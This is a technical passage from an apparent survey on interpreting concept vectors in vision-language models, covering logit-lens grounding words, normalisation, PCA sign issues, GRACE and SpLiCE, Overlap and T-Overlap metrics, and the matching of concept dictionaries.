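The apparent meaning can also depend on which dataset the examples come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined neuron 221 of BERT, a language model from 2018. In one dataset, the sentences that activated it most seemed related to song titles, but in a set of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences were unrelated to song titles. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes such conflicts to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron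 responds to several different things.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so the result is relevant to concept vectors. They recommend distinguishing directions that have a meaning within one dataset from directions that keep the same meaning across all datasets. The "dog" concepts come only from COCO, so on present evidence they belong in the first group.

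Finally, the top images share more than one feature. If all five images for "playing" show a dog running on grass with a frisbee, the concept could stand for running, grass, frisbees or some combination of them. Printing the model's caption under each image shows whether the captions also share a phrase, such as "A black dog".

### Looking beyond the top five

The simplest improvement is to sample from the whole range of activations. For a semi-NMF concept labelled "brown dog", one could take ten photographs from near the maximum activation, ten from around half of it, ten from around a quarter, and ten with an activation of zero. Someone who doesn't know the activations then marks which photographs show a brown dog. If the share falls from 100% near the maximum to 50% around half of it, the label is reliable only for strong activations. If many of the photographs at zero show brown dogs,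 the concept misses many brown dogs and the label is too broad.

When features occur together, the researcher needs images that show one without the other, such as a dog running on a beach and a dog asleep on grass. If the "playing" concept is about running, its activation should be high for the running dog and low for the sleeping one. The opposite result would suggest that the concept is about grass, and moderate activations for both would suggest that it combines running and grass. COCO may contain few such photographs, in which case the researcher has to look elsewhere.

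Some concepts make sense only in comparison with a similar one. The top five images for each of Khayatan and colleagues' two hot dog concepts might seem to show the same concept. Comparing random members of the two clusters would be more informative, as would looking at photographs almost equally close to both centroids to see what changes at the border.

Any label should also be accurate for photographs that were not used to fit the dictionary, as in the manual check on the test images. A concept may come from a few near-identical pictures in Z, in which case its five most activating images would look consistent but it would rarely be active on new photographs. COCO's test images provide only weak protection against the problem in BERT, though, because they come from the same collection as the training images.

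Photographs from a second source would provide a stronger test. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and found that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. Someone studying "dog" could run a similar test by mixing COCO with other photo collections, extracting the vectors for all the images, and checking whether the top images for "black dog" still show black dogs in each collection.

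## Reading a concept from vocabulary logits

Five dogs running on grass with a frisbee can't show which of these things a concept is about. The concept vector itself provides separate evidence. It has the same 4,096 coordinates as the residual stream, so a researcher can multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix and see which words score highest. The vocabulary logits of concept *k* are

W_U u_k

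with one score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call this use of W_U on internal vectors the logit lens, after a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Parekh and colleagues turn the scores into a short list in three steps:

1. Compute W_U u_k.
2. Take the 15 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Keep those that are English words of at least three characters, and drop stop words such as "the" and "with".

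The words that remain are the concept's grounding words. Parekh and colleagues describe them as the most probable tokens, and Khayatan and colleagues describe them as the tokens with the highest logits. Both descriptions give the same words because softmax doesn't change the tokens' order.

In the toy example, the concept (0, 1, 0) gives logits of 0 for "dog", 1 for "black", −1 for "white" and 0 for "puppy", so its top word is "black". Even a random vector has 15 highest-scoring tokens, so a list of them is informative only if the words fit together and match the concept's images.

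### Word lists from the two studies

An overview diagram by Parekh and colleagues gives "black", "large" and "dark" as the words for a "dog" concept, though the diagram may be only illustrative. Khayatan and colleagues print many lists for LLaVA, before and after they fine-tuned it to focus on places. Some of them are:

| Target token | Grounding words | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | player, professional, photograph, tennis | Tennis players |
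| Person | mountain, professional, winter, ski | Skiers |
| Person | body, ocean, wave, surf | Surfers |
| Bus | school, yellow, green, metal | School buses |
| Bus | red, car, van, tour | Tour buses |
| Bus | guide, ism, ing, ist | Unclear |

The first five are easy to interpret even without the images. The words also help when the images are ambiguous. For instance, "ocean" and "wave" suggest that the third concept is about surfing rather than, say, people in wetsuits.

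The "bus" lists look tidier than the raw output because Khayatan and colleagues show only words that occur in fewer than five concepts. This filter removes "bus", "vehicle" and other words that many k-means centroids share because each centroid contains the part common to all buses. The three steps above will probably produce more repetitive lists without it.

### Why a concept vector gives sensible words

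The model never produced the vector u_k. It produced vectors for photographs, and an algorithm then split them up. It isn't obvious that a matrix trained to decode whole vectors should also work on the pieces, but multiplication by a matrix is linear. If z_j is roughly a weighted sum of concepts, its logits are roughly the same weighted sum of the concepts' logits:

W_U z_j ≈ v_1j W_U u_1 + v_2j W_U u_2 + … + v_Kj W_U u_K

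For the black puppy, the sum is exact:

| | "dog" | "black" | "white" | "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × dog concept | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × black concept | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 × puppy concept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logits of the black puppy | 10 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

A concept's logits show how much each word's score rises for every unit of the concept in the vector. This is meaningful even if no photograph contains the concept alone. A k-means centroid is even easier to interpret, because its logits are the average logits of all photographs in the cluster.

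The equation leaves out the part of z_j that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, which may be up to about half of the squared total in DePALM. The argument also assumes that W_U suits the layer the vectors came from, but W_U was trained on the output of the last layer. In Parekh and colleagues' experiments, the words began to match the images only around layers 20 to 25.

Lys and colleagues got nonsense from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, including "AnchorStyles" and "AddTagHelper", which look like names from program code. The earliest layers decode to the input word because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Lys and colleagues note that models above 70 billion parameters don't commonly share the matrix, so the early layers of those models may not decode to anything readable.

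Colouring each patch of a picture by its logit for "cat" can show where a vision-language model represents a cat. An earlier study made such maps with LLaVA, but *Preserving Localized Patch Semantics in VLMs* (2026) reports that they work poorly in the newer Qwen2.5-VL because information about the image spreads from the visual tokens to the text tokens. The researchers add a term to the training loss to keep this information in the visual tokens. The spread is probably harmless or even helpful for CoX-LMM, which takes its vectors from a text position, but it would make the side experiment on visual tokens harder to repeat on a current model.

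### The missing normalisation

Both central papers describe how the model normalises its last state before applying W_U, but neither includes this step in the formula for a concept's words. Anyone repeating the work should check whether the public code adds it.

OPT, the language model in DePALM, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. With *g* for the weights and *b* for the biases, the model's logits for a photograph are

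W_U [ g × (z − mean(z)) / sd(z) + b ]

where the multiplication by *g* is coordinate by coordinate. The standard deviation is a single number for the whole vector, so dividing by it changes every logit by the same factor and leaves the order of a concept's words alone. The bias contributes the same amount to every photograph and so belongs to no particular concept. That leaves the mean and the weights. The matching formula for a concept is

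W_U [ g × (u_k − mean(u_k)) ]

Applying the normalisation takes almost no compute and can change the word list. Suppose a concept for young black dogs is (0, 4, 2). Without normalisation, "black" scores 4 and "puppy" scores 2. If the model's normalisation weights were 1, 0.5 and 2, the vector would become (0, 2, 4), and "puppy" would come first. Like the normalisation in LLaVA's language model, this example does not subtract the mean. Skipping the normalisation could cause a large error if one coordinate of a concept vector is much larger than the rest and the model's weights would have shrunk it.

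The five readable lists in the table suggest that the shortcut often works. I know of no test that measures how many words change when the step is included, though it would be easy to run.

### Fragments, filters and long words

Vocabularies contain many word fragments, which can score as high as whole words. In Khayatan and colleagues' last "bus" list, the tokens "ism", "ing" and "ist" are all word endings. A filter of the kind Parekh and colleagues describe could let them through, because all three have three letters and "ism" at least is in most dictionaries. The only real word left in the list is "guide", so a person can't tell from the text what the concept is.

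The opposite mistake also happens. A breed name such as "Dalmatian" is probably several tokens, so it has no single score. The word list for a Dalmatian concept could at best include the first piece of the name, and the filter would probably remove that piece. The remaining words might be "spotted" and "white", and a reader could easily mistake the concept for one about coat patterns.

Stop words also carry information. "With" and "under" don't help separate black dogs from brown ones, but they might matter for a concept about where the dog is relative to something else. The three-character minimum removes "TV", which would be useful for a concept about living rooms.

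The filter works on the top 15 tokens and doesn't replace those it removes. If ten of the 15 are fragments or punctuation, the concept is left with five words and will look less well described than one with 12. Printing the unfiltered list next to the filtered one shows whether a short list means a narrow concept or a lot of discarded tokens.

### Words for things that aren't in the picture

In the table, "professional" is listed for both the tennis players and the skiers, but a photograph usually doesn't show whether an athlete is paid. The language model has learned from text that "professional" goes with tennis players, and the word's score rises with the concept whether or not the image supports it. "Photograph" is equally uninformative about the content, because every image in COCO is a photograph. It may score highly because captions often begin with "A photograph of".

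The course slides *Explaining/Monitoring LMMs* (2025) include a list, possibly illustrative, with "nurse", "doctor", "mother" and "child". If the images behind such a list showed a woman in a white coat next to a child, "nurse", "doctor" and "mother" would fit her equally well, and a reader couldn't tell from the list which of the three the model had taken her for.

Words can also share a list because people use them in similar ways. Parekh and colleagues describe one concept in a test photograph as "black/white color". In the toy vocabulary, "black" and "white" point in opposite directions, so no concept can raise both. Real unembedding vectors for two colours are probably similar, since both words come before the same nouns. A list with "black" and "white" might mean black-and-white dogs, or only that the caption is likely to mention the dog's colour.

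The length of a word's unembedding vector also affects its score. Suppose the toy vocabulary also included "dark" with the row (0, 1.5, 1). The concept (0, 1, 0) would give "dark" a score of 1.5 and "black" a score of 1, although only "black" points in the concept's direction. Cosine similarity would rank "black" first, at 1 against 0.83, and is better for finding the word closest in meaning. Logits are the better guide to what the model might write, because the model itself uses dot products.

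A word in the list is good evidence about the image only if the top images also show it. If they don't, the word is still evidence of what the model associates with the concept, which is useful for finding stereotypes.

### The sign problem under PCA

With PCA, the images and words for a concept can describe different things. Selecting images by absolute activation takes them from both ends of an axis, while the highest logits come only from the positive end. We deduce this mismatch from the two formulas, and neither central paper tests it.

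The colour axis in the toy example is (0, 1, 0), and the four photographs have these activations:

| | Plain dog | Black dog | Puppy | Black puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Absolute value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four tie, so any of them could represent the axis. The axis's top word is "black", so a display of this concept could show the plain dog and the puppy above that word, though neither is black.

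If the software happened to return the axis as (0, −1, 0), the images would stay the same, but the top word would be "white", even though none of the four dogs is white.

The same problem arises with new photographs, because Parekh and colleagues also pick a photograph's most active concepts by absolute value. If positive and negative activations are equally common, about half of the photographs would receive words from the wrong end of their strongest axis. Parekh and colleagues found that PCA's words fitted the images less well than the other methods' words did. The sign problem may partly explain this, as may PCA's tendency to mix correlated attributes.

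The remedy is to treat each axis as two concepts. The words with the highest values in W_U u_k go with the most positive images, and those with the highest values in −W_U u_k go with the most negative ones.

### The tuned lens

Parekh and colleagues suggest the tuned lens as a more sophisticated way to find a concept's words. Belrose and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for language models. For each layer *l*, they train a matrix A_l and a bias b_l that translate the layer's vectors into the form that the last layer normally has:

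logits = W_U norm(A_l h + b_l)

Here *norm* is the model's own normalisation. Training makes the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities while the model's weights stay fixed.

The tuned lens should help most in the middle layers, where the plain logit lens gives nonsense. At layer 31 of 32, little is left to translate, so the words in the two central papers would probably stay much the same. To apply the tuned lens to a concept that is a direction, like "black", one should multiply by A_l and leave out b_l, for the same reason that one leaves out the bias in the normalisation.

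The translator's drawback is that it learns to predict the model's output. If the model is about to write "dog", a good translator raises the logit for "dog", even if the vector at that layer mostly represents fur and grass. This is ideal for finding out what the model will write, but it may be misleading about what a concept at layer 15 represents, so checking that the words agree with the concept's top images becomes even more important.

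### Descriptions written by another model

Another way to name a concept is to give its top images to a second vision-language model and ask it to describe what they share. The SAE study of LLaVA-NeXT-8B used LLaVA-72B for this. The method works at any layer, and a description can express "a dog lying next to a cat" or "a Dalmatian", which a list of single tokens can't.

The describing model is given only five pictures, not the concept vector, so its description has the same problems as any judgment of a concept from five pictures. If they all show a frisbee, the description will probably mention the frisbee. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) raises a similar objection for image classifiers, arguing that models such as LLaVA can caption a picture well but aren't designed to explain a classifier's decision.

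Labels written this way can also be too simple or too general, a problem Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) warn about for SAE concepts in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. For example, "a dog outdoors" would be true of the images for several different "dog" concepts. Also showing the describing model photographs with zero activation, and asking how the two sets differ, should make the labels more specific.

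Descriptions are most useful alongside the vocabulary logits, because the two come from different evidence. If the description is "black dogs on sofas" and the words from the logits are "black", "dark" and "large", the sofa probably appears in the five images by coincidence.

### Methods that begin from a word list

Instead of finding concepts and then naming them, one can start with the names. CLIP has a text encoder that maps words into the same space as its image embeddings, so every word in a list has a vector that one can compare directly with a picture. SpLiCE, a method from 2024, describes an image's embedding *z* as a sparse sum of such word vectors. As Peirone and colleagues write it, with the word vectors as the columns of C, it minimises

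‖z − Cw‖² + ‖w‖₁

This is nearly the same rule CoX-LMM uses to find the activations of a new photograph, except that a fixed dictionary of words replaces the learned concepts. Each weight in *w* corresponds to a word, so the weights need no interpretation.

Peirone and colleagues object that CLIP's image and text embeddings have different geometries, so no sum of word vectors can fully reproduce an image's embedding. SpLiCE also treats every image separately, and nothing encourages it to use the same words for similar images. Their own method, GRACE, learns one mapping for all images in four steps:

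1. Compute the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each word's.
2. Multiply each similarity by a factor between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the image, so that fewer near-synonyms count.
3. Apply softmax, which gives positive weights *w* that add up to 1.
4. Add up the weighted word vectors and apply a learned orthogonal matrix Q, which leaves the angles between words unchanged: z̃ = QCw.

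The training objective has three parts, L = L_rec + λ_r L_reg + λ_c L_con. The first is

L_rec = −Σ_i log [ exp(z̃_i · z_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̃_i · z_k / τ) ] + ‖Z̃ᵀZ̃ − ZᵀZ‖²

where the columns of Z and Z̃ are the original and reconstructed embeddings of a batch of images, scaled to length 1, and τ is a constant. The first term requires each reconstruction to be closer to its own original than to the others. The second requires the similarities between images to stay the same. The toy black dog and puppy have a cosine similarity of 0.91, for example, and their reconstructions should too, even if both have moved.

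The second part favours sparse weights:

L_reg = (1 − ω) Σ_i Σ_k log(w_ik + ε)

The logarithm is very low for weights near zero, so the model lowers this term by using few words per image. A smaller ω strengthens this effect, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The third part, L_con, makes the weights similar for inputs in the same category, such as two cooking videos, and different for inputs in different categories. GRACE therefore uses category labels but needs no concept labels.

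Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE on images with CLIP and on videos with a newer encoder, Perception Encoder:

| | Original embeddings | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of how similar two videos are | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.563 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 62% | 43% | 48% |
| Faithfulness to the original ImageNet predictions | – | 51% | 60% |
| Correct caption ranked first for a COCO image | 52% | 32% | 42% |
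| Mean average precision in predicting a video's type of activity from the weights | – | 86% | 73% |
| Concepts used for that prediction | – | 633 | 28 |

GRACE is better than SpLiCE on most measures and uses far fewer concepts, so people have much less to read. But both lose much of the information in the embeddings. On Flowers102, a test of recognizing flower species, accuracy fell from 63% to 32% with GRACE. Peirone and colleagues describe GRACE as slightly less accurate than SpLiCE at predicting the type of activity, but the gap is 13 points, which is more than slight.

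The result on human ratings depends on comparing the two videos' weights. When Peirone and colleagues compared the reconstructed embeddings instead, GRACE's correlation fell to 0.415, below SpLiCE's 0.447. With the weights, GRACE did much better than SpLiCE on location (0.563 against 0.437) but worse on the main objects (0.586 against 0.621). Training on category labels may have contributed to this pattern, since videos of the same activity often have similar settings.

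GRACE's correlation fell only slightly, from 0.563 to 0.523, when 414 terms suggested by GPT-5.4 replaced the 2,139 terms from video captions. But this approach can't name concepts missing from its word list, so it is weak at discovering unexpected ones.

It doesn't get rid of associated words either. GRACE's strongest concepts for pictures of volcanoes included "chile" and "indonesia". The strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo", and oscilloscopes activated "casio g", apparently because of their digital displays. Peirone and colleagues reasonably present these as biases that their method helps to find, but such words would mislead someone who wanted a description of the picture.

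SpLiCE and GRACE decompose an image encoder's embeddings, so they can show what information about a photograph is available before the language model starts, but not what the residual stream contains when the model writes "dog". The language model has no text encoder to supply word vectors that match its internal states.

The closest substitute is the unembedding matrix itself. One could look for a sparse, non-negative combination of its rows that approximates a concept vector:

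minimise ‖u_k − W_Uᵀw‖² + λ‖w‖₁ subject to w ≥ 0

Such a list would include few near-synonyms, unlike the top 15 logits, because once "black" accounts for a direction, adding "dark" hardly improves the fit. The remaining error would also measure how much of the concept the words fail to capture.

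## Measuring how much concepts overlap

Once each concept has a list of grounding words, a researcher can compare two concepts by counting the words their lists share. Both central papers do this with similar formulas but for different purposes.

### Overlap and T-Overlap

Parekh and colleagues wanted to know whether a dictionary repeats itself. If T_k is the list of grounding words for concept *k* and |T_k| is its length, the score of that concept is

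Overlap(u_k) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_{l≠k} |T_k ∩ T_l| / |T_k|

The dictionary's Overlap is the average of this score over all K concepts. It is 0 if no two concepts share a word and 1 if all the lists are identical. Lower is better, because a reader learns little more from 20 concepts with the same words than from one.

Khayatan and colleagues instead ask whether two given concepts, *u* and *u′*, match. Usually one comes from a model before fine-tuning and the other from the same model afterwards:

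T-Overlap(u, u′) = 100 × |T(u) ∩ T(u′)| / |T(u)|

A high T-Overlap means that the two concepts are alike. It is a percentage, while Overlap is a fraction.

One can also compute Overlap word by word. Each word in a concept's list is scored by the share of the other concepts that also list it, and Overlap is the average of these scores. With 20 concepts, an Overlap of 0.5 means that a word in one concept's list appears, on average, in 9.5 of the other 19 lists.

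Both formulas divide by the length of the first list, so they are asymmetric when filtering leaves lists of different lengths. Suppose one concept keeps 4 words, and another keeps the same 4 plus 6 more. T-Overlap is 100% when the shorter list comes first and 40% when the longer one does. Khayatan and colleagues divide by the length of the original concept's list when they measure change, so a list that grows from those 4 words to all 10 would seem unchanged, while one that shrinks from 10 to 4 would seem to have lost 60%. The Overlap of a whole dictionary counts each pair once in each direction, so the asymmetry affects only the scores of single concepts. A concept with no words left after filtering has no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

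### Results by method

Parekh and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and semi-NMF with a simple baseline, whose 20 concepts are the longest vectors in Z:

| Overlap (lower is better) | Simple baseline | K-means | PCA | Semi-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DePALM, dog | 0.371 | 0.501 | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| DePALM, bus | 0.622 | 0.487 | 0.002 | 0.177 |
| DePALM, train | 0.619 | 0.367 | 0.015 | 0.107 |
| DePALM, cat | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.146 |
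| DePALM, average of 30 further nouns | 0.443 | 0.452 | 0.050 | 0.156 |
| LLaVA, dog | 0.435 | 0.429 | 0.008 | 0.149 |
| LLaVA, bus | 0.464 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 0.124 |
| LLaVA, train | 0.315 | 0.382 | 0.024 | 0.087 |
| LLaVA, cat | 0.479 | 0.554 | 0.013 | 0.166 |

K-means has a much higher Overlap than semi-NMF in every row, and PCA's Overlap is always close to zero. For "dog" in DePALM, a typical k-means word also appears in nine or ten of the other lists, while a typical semi-NMF word appears in one or two.

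Random lists of words would score as well on Overlap as PCA does. Two random sets of 10 words from a vocabulary of 20,000 share 0.005 words on average, which is an Overlap of 0.0005. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish distinct concepts from noise, and is useful only if the words also fit the images. PCA's words fit them less well, so Parekh and colleagues preferred semi-NMF despite PCA's low Overlap.

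### Why k-means concepts share so many words

Parekh and colleagues think this is probably because k-means and the simple baseline assign each photograph to a single concept, which limits how much of the data's complexity they can capture. PCA and semi-NMF can use the whole dictionary for each photograph. Parekh and colleagues attribute PCA's near-zero scores to its concept vectors being at right angles to each other.

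Vectors at right angles can still have overlapping word lists. In the toy vocabulary, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 0) are at right angles, but the top two words are "dog" and "black" for the first and "white" and "dog" for the second, so half of each list is shared.

A second explanation comes from the arithmetic of averages. Any centroid is the mean *m* of all the vectors plus a difference d_k, so its logits are

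W_U u_k = W_U m + W_U d_k

The first term is the same for every centroid. For a target token such as "dog", it raises "dog" and the words that could have replaced it. If this term is large compared with the differences, the same words top every list. PCA removes *m* before finding directions, so its concepts don't have this term.

In the toy example with K = 2, the mean is (10, 2, 1):

| | "dog" | "black" | "white" | "puppy" | Top words |
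|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-black dogs, (10, 0, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | dog, puppy |
| Black dogs, (10, 4, 1) | 10 | 4 | −4 | 1 | dog, black |
| Non-black dogs minus the mean, (0, −2, 0) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | white |
| Black dogs minus the mean, (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | black |

The top word for both original centroids is "dog", but their second words differ, so their top two words overlap by half. After the mean is subtracted, the top word is "white" for one centroid and "black" for the other, and no other word scores above zero.

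The two explanations are compatible. If a photograph is assigned only one concept, that concept has to include what all dogs share. The second explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract *m* from each centroid in a finished dictionary and decode the results. K-means doesn't need to be rerun, because subtracting *m* from all the vectors leaves the distances between them, and therefore the clusters, unchanged.

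The new words, however, come from a centred centroid, so they describe how a cluster differs from the rest. They are easy to misread as a description of the photographs. For example, neither the plain dog nor the puppy is white, and "white" here only means less black than the average dog.

Two results from Parekh and colleagues fit the shared-mean explanation. Each concept in the simple baseline is a complete vector rather than an average, so it still contains the shared part, and the baseline's Overlap for the 30 further nouns is almost the same as that of k-means. K-means also had a higher Overlap for terms of several tokens (0.746 for "cell phone", 0.704 for "stop sign" and 0.579 for "traffic light") than its average of 0.452 for single-token nouns. This fits because "phone" is nearly the only possible continuation after "cell", so the vectors that predict it should have even more in common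 than those for "dog". The evidence is suggestive at best. The simple baseline also assigns each photograph to one concept, so its score fits the first explanation equally well.

### Tests on real models

The clearest test on decoded words uses GPT-2 XL, a text-only model from 2019. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories each for fantasy, science fiction and sports. They averaged GPT-2 XL's residual-stream vectors over each genre and decoded the averages with the logit lens. At layer 29, all three genres had the same top five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted an overall mean, fantasy had "enchanted" and "mystical", science fiction had "humankind" and "interstellar", and sports had "victorious" and "cheering".

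Overlap can be calculated from the 15-word lists that the paper prints for layer 40. It is 0.80 before the subtraction and 0.02 after it, when the only shared word is "millennia", which appears in two genres' lists. Removing the stop words "in", "very" and "more" from the pre-subtraction lists lowers Overlap only from 0.80 to 0.75.

This method takes the mean from a sample of general training text. Subtracting that mean would leave the "dog" part in every centroid of a dictionary about "dog", so one should subtract the mean of the "dog" vectors instead. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that Llama 2 models have a much smaller general offset than some other models. LLaVA's language model is based on Llama 2, but its k-means Overlap is about as high as DePALM's. This suggests that the shared words come mainly from the target token and less from an offset common to all text.

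Studies of k-means centroids have compared them by cosine similarity instead of by words. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered vectors from Pythia-160m, a small language model, and from the image model DINOv2. The average cosine similarity between two centroids was 0.362 in Pythia and 0.298 in DINOv2. Subtracting the mean reduced these averages to 0.002 and −0.001. They compare uncentred centroids to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. In speech models, *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (2025) reports similarities between centroids of around 0.6, falling to nearly 0 after preprocessing.

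The values after centring are weaker evidence than they look. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) has a short proof that they are close to an accounting identity. Centred vectors d_1 to d_K add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

Σ_k ‖d_k‖² + Σ_{k≠l} d_k · d_l = 0

If all the vectors have the same length after centring, their average cosine similarity is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the model has learned. That is −1 for two concepts, about −0.05 for 20 and practically 0 for thousands. The researchers withdrew some evidence from one of their earlier reports for this reason. Brzozowski and Chung's figures from before centring are the informative ones, and they show that the shared mean is large.

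Centring constrains word lists less. It makes each word's score average to zero over all the photographs, so no word can score above zero in every cluster, but a word can still be near the top of half the lists. If 20 centred concepts formed two groups of 10, with identical lists within each group and no words shared between the groups, Overlap would be 9/19, or 0.47. Centring therefore doesn't guarantee a low Overlap, so a low value is still evidence about the concepts.

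Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from current vision-language models in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*. For each of three models (Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B), they averaged the vectors for each of six emotions, such as anger and happiness, subtracted the mean of the six averages, and decoded the results through the final normalisation and the unembedding. The top words generally described the right emotion, and the lowest-scoring words often described the opposite one. They also removed directions that vary among neutral images or texts, so one can't tell how much of this is due to subtracting the mean.

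Centring seems to be common for CLIP embeddings. The k-means baseline in *SCoCCA* (2026) clusters centred image embeddings. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) recommends centring text embeddings because a large shared component can obscure the differences between concepts. But nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of Overlap for a vision-language model's k-means concepts before and after subtracting the mean. With a saved dictionary, this would take one subtraction and one matrix multiplication.

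### Same score, different dictionaries

Two very different dictionaries can both have an Overlap of about 0.5. In the first, half the words in each list are the same everywhere ("dog", "puppy", "pet") and the other half are unique, so the dictionary has 20 distinct concepts whose lists share some words. In the second, the concepts form the two groups of 10 described above, so the words distinguish only two concepts. If the shared-mean explanation is right, we should see the first kind. The filtered "bus" lists from Khayatan and colleagues support this, because several clearly describe different buses once the frequent words are removed. Printing the number of lists in which each word appears helps show which kind of dictionary one has.

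Hiding frequent words is fine for display, but it makes any Overlap score calculated afterwards misleading. The filter keeps only words that occur in at most four of the 20 concepts, so each word can appear in at most three of the other 19 lists, and Overlap can't exceed 3/19, or about 0.16, for any method. The filter would also remove "yellow" if six of the concepts were kinds of yellow bus. Subtracting the mean is gentler, because "yellow" keeps a high score in clusters that are yellower than average.

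Overlap also depends on the length of the word lists. For the two original toy centroids, it is 1 with one word per list, 0.5 with two, and 1 again with all four. Parekh and colleagues always take 15 tokens before filtering, so their comparison of methods is fair in this respect. Since Overlap also tends to fall as K grows, scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same K, number of tokens and filter.

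Both measures count only exact matches between words. In the centred science-fiction list from GPT-2 XL, "humanity", "Humanity", "humankind", "mankind" and "Mankind" count as five different words. If one dog concept had "dark" and another had "darker", the two words would not count as a match. Ignoring capitals and reducing words to their base form, as Liao and colleagues did with their concept descriptions, handles the easy cases.

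Peirone and colleagues used k-means on text embeddings to sort their vocabulary into 120 groups of related words. In the median case, GRACE's 25 strongest concepts for an image class came from 16 different groups, compared with 9 without the small network that reduces near-synonyms. To account for true synonyms, one could replace each grounding word with its group before computing Overlap. But the typical group contains about 110 words, so "black" and "brown" might share a group, which would make two colour concepts look identical.

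Some overlap is real, and neither centring nor better word matching should remove it. If black dogs in the collection often lie on sofas, two concepts may both have "sofa" in their lists. *ConceptBasis* (2026) describes a way to separate attributes that occur together. A language model labels every image for 256 concepts, and a single regression then estimates all the concept directions, so the direction for "black" doesn't also represent sofas. This method requires naming the concepts in advance.

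T-Overlap needs its own baseline. In LLaVA, two different k-means concepts for the same word share 38% to 55% of their words on average, according to figures from Parekh and colleagues. A T-Overlap of 50% between a concept and its supposed match may therefore show only that both relate to the same word, such as "bus". A fair baseline is the average T-Overlap between concepts that are not matches, computed from the same word lists.

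### Other ways to compare concepts

The **Jaccard index** divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. It is symmetric, so the lists of 4 and 10 words above score 0.4 in both directions. Its values are lower than Overlap's. For example, two lists of equal length that share half their words score only 0.33.

**Cosine similarity** compares the concept vectors directly and needs no word lists, so filters and synonyms don't affect it. But it depends strongly on the mean, and centring changes the similarity of the two toy centroids from 0.93 to −1. For a whole dictionary, averaging the squared similarities avoids the accounting identity, because positive and negative values can't cancel.

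Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects on a model. Xing and colleagues derived one set of emotion vectors from stories and another from images. Within a model, the two vectors for the same emotion had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, yet adding either one at the image positions had similar effects on how the model interpreted a face. Those similarities are far below 1 but well above what random directions would give, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

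**Shared images** are another way to measure overlap. They are useless within one k-means dictionary, because no two clusters share any. PCA and semi-NMF concepts can share top images, but five per concept are too few to measure a degree of similarity. Shared images are more useful for comparing two models that have vectors for the same photographs, since one can count how many members of a "black dog" cluster in the first model fall in the same cluster in the second. Two unrelated clusters of 185 photographs, out of 3,693, would share about 9 by chance. This comparison doesn't depend on the vocabulary or coordinates of either model.

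**Word-embedding similarity** replaces each grounding word with a vector from a text encoder, averages the vectors in each list and compares the averages. "Dark" and "darker" then count as nearly the same. But "black" and "white" probably also have similar embeddings, so the measure may give a high similarity score to concepts a researcher wants to separate. The embeddings also need centring.

### Matching two dictionaries

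Before calculating T-Overlap between two models, a researcher has to decide which concepts to compare, since concept 7 in one dictionary has no particular connection with concept 7 in the other. Khayatan and colleagues use two rules. The first matches each concept in dictionary A with the concept in B that has the highest cosine similarity:

m(i) = argmax_j cos(u_i^a, u_j^b)

Several concepts in A can have the same nearest match, and some concepts in B may have none. The second rule requires one-to-one pairs. Khayatan and colleagues describe it as an optimal transport problem, where γ_ij is 1 if the rule pairs concept *i* with concept *j* and 0 otherwise:

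minimise Σ_ij γ_ij (1 − S_ij)

S_ij is the cosine similarity, and every row and column of γ must add up to 1. Finding the best γ is then an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. For 20 concepts this takes a fraction of a second, even though there are more than two quintillion possible pairings.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose these are the similarities between two small dictionaries:

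| | Black dog in B | Puppy in B |
|---|---|---|
| Black dog in A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Brown dog in A | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The nearest-match rule pairs both concepts in A with the black dog in B and leaves the puppy unmatched. The one-to-one rule uses the pairing with the larger total. The two possible totals are 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so it pairs A's black dog with B's puppy, even though B has an almost identical black dog.

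Nearest matching is therefore better for tracking what became of a particular concept, and Khayatan and colleagues use it to measure change during fine-tuning. One-to-one matching includes every concept in both dictionaries, and they use it to test how well they can reconstruct all the fine-tuned concepts. It also matches new concepts even when they have no real counterpart, so the similarity of each pair is worth checking as well as the average. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that future work try more sophisticated similarity measures and matching algorithms.

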